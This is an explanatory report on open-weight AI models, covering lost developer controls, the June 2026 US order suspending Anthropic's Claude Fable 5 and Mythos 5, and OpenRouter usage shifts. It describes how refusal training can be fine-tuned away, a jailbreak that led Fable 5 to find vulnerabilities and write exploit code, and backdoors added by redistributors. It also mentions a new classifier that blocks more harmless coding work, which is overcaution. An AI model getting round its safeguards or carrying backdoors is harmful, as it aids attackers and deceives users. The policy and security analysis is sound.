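# Open-weight AI models: effects on regulatory control and cybersecurity risk

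## What publishing a model's weights changes

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes the model's trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or shares them only with chosen hosts, so users can reach the model only through an online service. Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

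Governments can pressure the operator of a closed model, who can monitor its use, restrict it or switch it off, but a downloaded model has no such operator. Publishing weights also matters for computer security because the skills that let a model repair software also let it attack software, and open-weight models are no longer far behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the gap in hacking skill at four to seven months.

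### What the developer hands over

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights. The program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights and turns the result back into text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output improves, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned about French grammar or network protocols. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can therefore run the model without its maker's involvement.

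Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, shows how large open-weight models can be. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at any moment. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell it. Willison (2026) remarks in *Inkling* that the company disclosed almost nothing of interest about the training data.

"Open-source" is usually the wrong term for open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reserves it for models whose developers also share the training code and data, and let people use them for any purpose. Llama does not qualify because Meta restricts its use through the licence and does not share the training code. People who have only the weights can run a model, test it and train it further, but they cannot rebuild it or check the code and data used to train it.

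Closed models also vary in how much access they allow. Some are used only inside the company, while others are available through a chat application or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. A few providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because the developer's operational control ends there.

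Users can adapt an open-weight model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, study its internals, and build on it knowing that no provider will change or retire it. They can also keep their data on their own computers. Most of what the developer loses follows from these same benefits. For example, if a hospital can run a model without sending patient records anywhere, nobody outside the hospital can see what the model is doing there.

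### One request, two models

A user who wants a closed model's help breaking into a company's network first needs an account, and the provider can ask for identification, turn away customers from certain countries and cap the number of requests. A classifier, a smaller automated system that looks for dangerous content, then checks the request. Anthropic says it uses such classifiers with Claude Fable 5, one of its frontier models (the most capable of their time), to detect potentially harmful cybersecurity tasks during the conversation. If the request gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse because its developer trained it to.

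Providers do much of this work afterwards, searching their records for patterns that no single message would reveal and closing accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The company can act on any breach of its terms, including use from an unsupported region, so the figure is a poor measure of how many of those users were dangerous. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) says that in serious cases it stops the activity, uses what it has learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, passes intelligence to the authorities.

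As a last resort, a provider can withdraw a model that it hosts itself. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

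A user who runs a downloaded model on their own machine needs no account, and no classifier screens their use unless they install one. The model may still refuse requests, but the user can modify it or download a version that someone else has modified. Nobody keeps a record of the use, so nobody notices patterns in it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists seven controls that a developer loses: monitoring use, limiting its rate, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The loss applies to each copy separately. When an inference host, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it, serves a copy, the host has some of these controls.

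| Control | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, rate limits, bans | The provider applies them to every user | Hosts can apply them to their own customers; a private copy has none |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them | Whoever runs the copy decides, and can switch them off |
| Monitoring and investigation | The provider sees all traffic | Each host sees only its own |
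| Trained-in refusals | The provider decides who may train the model further | Anyone with the weights and the means can train them away |
| Corrections | They reach every user at once | They reach users who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | The provider ends the service | Download sites can remove their listing; existing copies remain |

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) regard download platforms and the businesses that deploy the models as the main remaining means of control, but both are weak. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, can delete a model's page, which deters casual misusers, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can find a copy stored or reposted elsewhere. Tse and colleagues add that a developer's usage rules are often lost when someone uploads an altered version. It remains unsettled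 who is responsible when such a version causes harm.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back, so it has to judge the danger before release. Some developers therefore release in steps. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example for other developers, but several of them work at Z.AI, so their assessment is hardly neutral. Although releasing in steps gives a developer more time and evidence, once the weights are public it has no more control than if it had published them on the first day.

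Closed models also carry risks. In an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published, the signatories warn that intruders can breach closed models and that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past closed providers' safeguards at a high rate. They add that stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of published weights, possibly with no mitigations, though they knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. Still, the provider of a closed model can act when it discovers a failure.

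### Safeguards inside the weights

Filters and account checks are software separate from a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. To include a safeguard in the weights, a developer has to build it in during training. The usual method is refusal training, which trains the model on examples of declining harmful requests.

Refusal training is weak because it changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can train the model further toward different behaviour, using the same kinds of tools as the developer. AISI's 2025 review *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* estimates that current safety fine-tuning can be undone in minutes. Users sometimes weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose. Casper and colleagues think that enough further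 training can undo any model's safeguards, and that defences can therefore at best make removing them laborious.

Tse and colleagues expect that only well-resourced groups can alter the largest models, which need a great deal of computing power. But a single group can post its altered version for everyone else to use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions with their refusals removed. That count measures how many models are available, but nobody is in a position to observe how many people use them to do harm.

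Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is more robust than adding defences after training, because it leaves less knowledge to recover. In experiments by AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, models trained this way resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added later, with little loss of other abilities.

Most of the clear successes of data filtering, however, concern biology, where much of the danger lies in particular facts and protocols that a developer can find and remove. Casper and colleagues list the knowledge shared by offensive hacking and defensive security among the unsolved cases. A model that understands why code is unsafe is useful to both attackers and defenders, and it is hard to see which documents a developer would delete. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, and one attempt to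 filter data for gpt-oss proved ineffective. Tse and colleagues note that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies in the conversation.

For the hacking cases, it is safest to assume that a capable open-weight model will eventually be available without its refusals. Thinking Machines Lab assumes this about its own product. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published two weeks after Inkling, the company writes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight release.

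### Three ways to get an open-weight model

The most independent way to use an open-weight model is to download the weights and run them oneself. Nobody else sees the requests, and the only running cost is computing. That cost is considerable for the strongest models. At one byte per parameter, Inkling's weights would fill 975 gigabytes, dozens of times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Smaller models fit on modest machines, and engineers can shrink large ones by storing each number less precisely, usually with some loss of quality.

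Most people and many companies will find it easier to rent access to an open-weight model than to run it themselves. An inference host loads the weights onto its own machines and charges by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word. The developer can be one of these hosts. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's full weights were on Hugging Face and that the company also offered the model for fine-tuning on Tinker, its own paid service. Thinking Machines can monitor customers and cut them off on Tinker, but not when they use the model on someone else's servers.

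The remaining way to use an open-weight model is through a routing platform such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many inference hosts through a single interface. Customers can choose from many models without dealing with each host, but the text of every request passes through both the platform and a host, and customers may have given little thought to the host.

When people rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, some of the control lost by publishing the weights returns. The host has user accounts, can see and filter traffic, and can ban customers and comply with court orders. But it isn't the only source of the model, so a customer it bans can go to a host with laxer rules or download the weights. A government that wants to restrict the model can still press the large hosts within its jurisdiction, though this would inconvenience many ordinary users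 and hinder a determined attacker much less.

### Marginal risk

Since publication is permanent, developers and regulators need a test for when it is acceptable. The usual test is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. By this reasoning, withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already on Hugging Face, while releasing it still brings the benefits. Even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps Claude closed, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

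Thinking Machines Lab applied this test to its Inkling model. It ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and then trained variants of the model to comply with harmful requests, to see what an attacker could do with it after removing its refusals. The variants gave no help with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks beyond what existing open-weight models offered. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. Testing these variants was the right procedure because refusals are easy to remove. But the conclusion depends on the comparison with other open-weight models, and on stronger ones already being available.

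Bengio and colleagues object that each release can look acceptable compared with the one before while the total risk climbs substantially. If, hypothetically, every release raised the risk by 5 percent over the previous level, ten releases would raise it by about 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Irreversibility makes this worse, because every published model permanently becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison.

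Developers also choose the baseline for judging a new model's risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they may compare the model with unaided humans, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. The result can be a "boiling frog" in which absolute risk rises unnoticed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one a "slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

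Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Marginal risk is a sensible guide to whether withholding one particular model would help, but governments need a fixed baseline to judge whether the accumulated risk has become too high. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. However, no single developer has much reason to be the first to withhold a model if its rivals keep publishing theirs.

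### Danger to others and danger to the user

"Is this open-weight model secure?" can mean two things, and the measures that help with one often do nothing for the other.

Publishing a model's weights can raise the question of what people can do to others with the model, such as finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Here the user is the possible attacker. The relevant factors are the model's capability once its refusals are gone, the marginal risk, and what defenders can do with the same weights.

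The security question can also be about what the model, or the company hosting it, can do to its user. Casper and colleagues point out that many parties often modify and redistribute an open-weight model in turn, frequently across borders, and that any of them could introduce harmful behaviour. That includes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A host handles the user's text and can leak it.

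The risk to users depends considerably on how they obtain the model. Running the weights on their own machines removes the risk of a leak by a hosting company, but not the risk of a backdoor in the weights. Renting access from a careful host leaves the hardware to professionals but requires users to trust one more company, and a routing platform adds another. How an attacker obtains the model matters less to the attacker's victims, because an attacker who dislikes one host's rules can choose a different host.

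## The June 2026 order that switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and within hours the company had switched both off for everyone. Because the models were closed, a single letter to Anthropic was enough to end access to them. The episode started an argument about whether such orders drive users towards open-weight models.

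### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and anyone could sign up for it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its models to find and fix software flaws. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports, citing a person close to the company, that the government helped test Fable 5 before the launch and approved it.

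Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The findings reached the government, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere, use either model, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

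Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could obey only by suspending the models for all users. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, says people can open accounts with little more than an email address, without being asked their citizenship, and can disguise their location with a cheap commercial service. An American could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner. Older Claude models kept running. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that the US National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, also lost access.

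*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, argues that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans as well, and chose export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by closing the service. This is an inference about motive, but it fits what an official told Axios, that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

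### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide the next day.

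By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sends blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more of ordinary customers' harmless coding and debugging work than before. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its strongest new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

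The threat of restrictions remained after the order was withdrawn. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The June executive order on AI invites developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about the executive order in July, a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not (S&P Global, 2026). Fortune (2026) calls the result "essentially a licensing regime". The scheme is formally voluntary, and the R Street Institute points out that the same executive order rules out mandatory licensing, but after the Fable 5 episode a company would be taking a risk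 by treating it as optional.

### Is using a model an export?

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, even in conversation, counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Without public rulemaking, BIS can also tell a single company that it now needs a licence by sending it a private "is informed" letter, as it did with Anthropic.

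Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds a factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services, because the models are skilled at hacking, but no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

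The harder question is whether anything left the country. Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers, and a customer in Lyon sent text and got text back. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes several things the government could claim to control. The weights fit most clearly, because whoever has them has the technology. But a control on the weights alone would have affected no customers, only those Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The government could also claim to control the model's answers. If the model writes working attack code, that code may be information that someone needs to use a controlled item, and Anthropic clearly does send its answers abroad. The broadest claim is that any use of the running model is an export, and Lutnick's letter appears to depend on that claim.

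Commerce has an argument for that broad claim. With enough questions and answers, a rival laboratory can train its own model to imitate another, a process called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. On this view, unlimited use of a model lets others gradually copy its abilities, and the law should treat that copying like a transfer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why existing rules weigh against treating access to the model as an export. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay's best argument is that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it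 to something like the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should hardly make a chat with a model one. The essay also rejects the theory based on the models' answers in this case, because Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular outputs.

Past practice also favours the objectors. Mayer Brown cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the agency's website, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The firm takes this as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power. A bill can also confirm a power that an agency already holds, so I put less weight on the bill than on the three opinions.

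The objection therefore looks stronger than the government's reading, at least for ordinary customers. The order ended before any ruling settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that in such cases access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays in the country. Publishing weights sends the technology itself abroad, yet these restrictions have so far not been applied to open-weight models because nobody can contain them after release.

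### The case for suspending first

Officials feared that foreign military intelligence services would use the models for hacking. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the account that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the day after the order. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Semafor, a news outlet, cited an unnamed source who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

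In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer, Loveless, makes the case for stopping the possible export at once and arguing about the technical merits afterwards. This is reasonable because Anthropic can restore a suspended model, as it did, but nobody can take back what an intelligence service has stolen by using one. An official also told Axios that the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. But some of the organisations that lost Mythos 5 were using it to find and repair flaws, so the suspension slowed defenders too.

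Anthropic disputes how much the jailbreak revealed. When it tested other models, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. This argument from marginal risk is persuasive on the Amazon report alone. But the report covers only what one group of researchers obtained, and officials could reasonably worry about what a more determined group would get from the same underlying model. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities, but that someone probably will in time.

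A short pause while both sides examined the bypass seems defensible on these facts, but the way Lutnick imposed it is much harder to defend. He gave Anthropic no details of the concern, and the government put no similar control on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. Kessler later told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, but that other departments had not formally reviewed it.

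### Suppliers that offered a way out

Politicians outside the United States cared less about the details of the jailbreak than about the speed of the cut-off, which strengthened demands for "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should control the models, computers and data it depends on. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe's warning that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The European Union, which depends on outside countries for more than 80 percent of its technology, had proposed new laws on chips and cloud computing on 3 June, before the order, so the shutdown gave an existing campaign its best example.

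The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concedes that hosting American services in France might help in negotiations but would not stop Washington from having them switched off. Customers need a model that keeps working when its supplier stops cooperating, and several companies said they could provide one.

The French company Mistral has the most direct claim, because it publishes open-weight models. It also sells assistants and services built on them, including to the French state. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had warned about American control for two years. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* reports that Mensch also admits Mistral does not yet have the best language models. Bull, a French supplier of computing systems, also used the shutdown to promote its own offer. It asks customers whether a foreign government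 can reach their model, their data and their day-to-day operations, which are useful questions, though Bull profits from the answers.

Palantir, an American company that installs data and AI software inside its customers' own systems, published a nine-point post on AI sovereignty that includes the line "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate." Palantir also packages open models from the chipmaker Nvidia for US government agencies. A customer who buys that package depends on Palantir instead of Anthropic. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* notes that France's foreign intelligence service has dropped Palantir for a domestic rival, based on similar reasoning.

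In Tokyo, Sakana AI advertised its new Fugu Ultra as frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Fugu Ultra is a paid online service, and Sakana has not offered it as a download. It splits a task among other models and combines their answers. If one provider withdraws, Fugu sends the work to another. That protects customers against losing a single supplier, but an order covering several American companies at once could still shrink the pool of models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* mentions plans to add open models and the company's own in later months, which would help. Customers would still depend on Sakana itself.

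### Does pressure on closed models push users to open ones?

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the order backfired. When a government removes a closed model overnight without explaining why, businesses that built products on it conclude that any American closed model carries the same risk, and look for an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. The strongest of these are Chinese, so Washington ends up with less control than before and its main rival gains customers. The paper points to China's Z.ai, which released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model anyone could run on their own hardware.

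Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of the timing was coincidence. This is plausible for the marketing. Z.ai wrote on social media about frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable", and its shares rose by more than 30 percent in a day. But GLM-5.2 must have been nearly ready before Lutnick wrote his letter, because a large model can't be trained overnight. Sakana told TechCrunch that its own timing was "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026). Neither the launches nor the rise in Z.ai's share price measures how many customers left a closed model.

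The argument holds only if customers fear another order enough to pay for protection. Lutnick withdrew this one after eighteen days. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so many customers could move to Opus 4.8 on the evening of the order. But the restricted release of GPT-5.6 and Kessler's warning suggested that it could happen again.

Open-weight models also have to be good enough for the work. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports DeepSeek's own estimate that it was three to six months behind the frontier. In the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier assumes a gap of less than a year. Many businesses could manage with a model that far behind, but not those that chose Fable 5 because nothing else could do the job, and the order hurt those customers most.

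Customers who want a hedge may choose a second closed supplier instead of an open-weight model, because it is easier to arrange than the hardware to run a model themselves. Gordon reports that Japan was considering OpenAI for its cyber defences. Those who do pick an open-weight model gain full protection only if they keep a copy and have somewhere to run it. A customer who rents GLM-5.2 from an American host still depends on a company subject to US government orders. Nolan cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China together hold roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so few other countries could run the largest models widely without them.

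Finally, the order must have caused the move. The Information spoke to developers and executives who said they had been hurt by building on Fable 5 and then losing it. This is direct evidence that some people changed their minds. But the same article also names rising costs as a cause, citing Coinbase, whose chief executive said the company was keeping its AI bill flat by trying open models. Chinese models already led usage on OpenRouter in the week of the order, which came on a Friday evening, too late to have caused that lead. Separating the two causes would require data on what former Fable 5 customers did next, including whether they came back in July.

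Even if some customers leave, the government can argue that the order was justified. Its stated aim was to keep the strongest hacking abilities from foreign intelligence services, and a gap of several months between closed and open-weight models gives defenders that long to repair their systems. This argument depends on the gap staying open and on defenders using the time. The order would not be worthwhile if it drove away paying customers while an adversary could download a model nearly as capable.

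## Price and the move to open-weight models on OpenRouter

Many of the public figures on whether the June order pushed customers towards open-weight models come from OpenRouter, a routing platform that publishes how many tokens each model handles. They show a large shift to Chinese models, most of them open-weight, that began months before the order. The most likely explanation is that these models became good enough for ordinary work while companies' AI bills were rising. However, OpenRouter carries only a small share of the world's AI traffic, and its customers are unusually willing to switch models.

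### The 100-trillion-token study

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the fullest account of the early shift. It analyses more than 100 trillion tokens from billions of requests, focusing on the thirteen months to November 2025. OpenRouter then offered over 300 models, and more than half of its use came from outside the United States.

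The researchers used OpenRouter's record of each request, which includes the time, model, host and number of tokens, but they did not see what people wrote. They located customers by billing address and totaled the tokens by week. They counted a model as open if its weights were public, and as Chinese if its developer was in China, Hong Kong or Taiwan. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on a Google classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25 percent of prompts, all from users who share their data in return for a discount. These users probably care more about price than most, so the breakdown by task is less reliable than the token counts.

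Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from a low of 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13.0 percent over the year. Open-weight models from other countries averaged 13.7 percent, and closed models from outside China about 70 percent. Use jumped when a strong open-weight model such as DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 came out, and it stayed up after the launch weeks, which suggests that people were using the models for actual work and not just trying them. Aubakirova and colleagues thought the market had reached an equilibrium with open-weight models at roughly 30 percent, but it lasted a few months at most.

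More than half of open-weight tokens in 2025 were used for roleplay, meaning interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, and 15 to 20 percent were used for programming. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that roleplayers like open-weight models because they often have looser content filters, a motive that has little to do with price or export controls. Roleplay made up a smaller share of tokens for Chinese models, about 33 percent, while programming and technology made up 39 percent.

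### From late 2025 to November 2026

OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in the week to 24 November 2025 and 210 trillion in the week to 22 November 2026, a 29-fold increase, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models accounted for most of the increase.

Sources give different dates for when Chinese models moved ahead of American ones, but the dates are compatible because they mark different events. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) puts the first week with a Chinese lead in February 2026. *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), an analysis of twelve months of the platform's public data by the French business site JDN, dates the lasting lead from about 19 March and puts Chinese models at close to two-thirds of use by July. Yicai Global reports that Chinese models had led for thirty consecutive weeks as of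 22 November, which means that run began at the end of April.

The weekly headlines exaggerate Chinese models' lead over American ones. Yicai Global reported 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones in the week to 22 November, a ratio of nearly six to one. But those totals cover only the nine most used models, six Chinese and three American, and leave out about 80 trillion tokens processed by models further down the ranking. Chinese models therefore had at least 53 percent of the platform's traffic and American models at least 9 percent. A Fortune (2026) commentary of 21 August estimated the Chinese share at more than 60 percent and the American share at about 30 percent, which is probably closer to the real balance.

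Use of American models grew even as their share of OpenRouter traffic fell. According to JDN, the platform grew from about 21 trillion tokens a month in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion eleven months later. If the American share fell from 70 to 30 percent over roughly the same time, as Fortune says, use of American models rose from about 15 trillion tokens a month to about 114 trillion, almost eightfold.

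The shift is more striking among US companies, which have the easiest access to American models. According to OpenRouter data published by CNBC in July and reported by Quartz (2026), Chinese models received 4.5 percent of US companies' tokens in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026 they received more than 30 percent every week, with a peak of 46 percent. Later estimates are higher. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg for a figure of roughly 60 percent in late July, and the financial site GuruFocus for 63 percent in the first week of that month. Fortune, however, gives 58 percent in mid-July as the record. These figures cannot all measure the same thing, and one likely reason is that the definition of a US company varies. If OpenRouter goes by billing address, as the 2025 study did, a foreign start-up that pays through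 an American office counts as American.

| Period | Share of tokens going to Chinese models | Whose tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest week, late 2024 | 1.2% (open-weight only) | All customers | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | US companies | CNBC, in Quartz |
| Highest weeks of 2025 | Nearly 30% (open-weight only) | All customers | Aubakirova and colleagues |
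| 8 February to early July 2026 | Above 30% every week, peak 46% | US companies | CNBC, in Quartz |
| July 2026 | Close to two-thirds | All customers | JDN |
| Late July 2026 | About 60% | US companies | Bloomberg, in eWeek |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | All customers | Yicai Global |

### What OpenRouter leaves out

Nagle and Yue, researchers whose work MIT Sloan describes, estimate that OpenRouter captures about 1 percent of the world's spending on running AI models. Its counts exclude direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic and use through large cloud companies, on customers' own machines or in consumer apps. JDN observes that OpenAI has never ranked first on the platform and thinks this is because most of its customers go directly to OpenAI.

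OpenRouter also attracts customers who are already open to trying an open-weight model because, as Nagle points out, its purpose is to let people swap between models. A bank with a two-year contract for a closed model has no reason to use it. OpenRouter data are therefore useful for studying what developers do when switching is easy, but they are a poor guide to what share of the whole market has switched.

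Use of open-weight models also rose on AI Gateway, a similar service run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that these models handled 29 percent of tokens in June, up from 11 percent in April. Data on company spending show a much smaller change. Among business customers of the payments company Ramp that buy AI, 6.1 percent paid for a model-serving platform in July, up from 4.5 percent in January, according to Ramp's index (Fortune, 2026). Such platforms offer open-weight and Chinese models among others, so the 6.1 percent may include businesses that use neither.

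"Chinese" and "open-weight" are different categories, although news stories often use the terms interchangeably. The 2025 study's three averages add up to a little under 97 percent, and the rest is presumably closed-weight Chinese models and rounding. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama are open-weight and American. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry, puts open-weight models of all nationalities at 69.1 percent of OpenRouter's classified tokens in a 2026 snapshot.

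### The bill for a billion tokens

Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input), so the bill depends on the ratio of input to output. Aubakirova and colleagues found that an average request had about 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, or fifteen to one. At that ratio, a company that uses a billion tokens a month buys 937.5 million input tokens and 62.5 million output tokens.

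Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, lists July 2026 prices in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $1.40 and $4.40. At those prices, a month's use of one billion tokens (937.5 million input and 62.5 million output) would have cost $12,500 with Claude Fable 5 and about $1,588 with GLM-5.2, roughly an eighth as much.

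| Model | Weights | Input, per million | Output, per million | One billion tokens | Running a standard test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $12,500 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $6,563 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $6,250 | $3,753 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $3,750 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $2,250 | $640 |
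| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1,588 | $712 |

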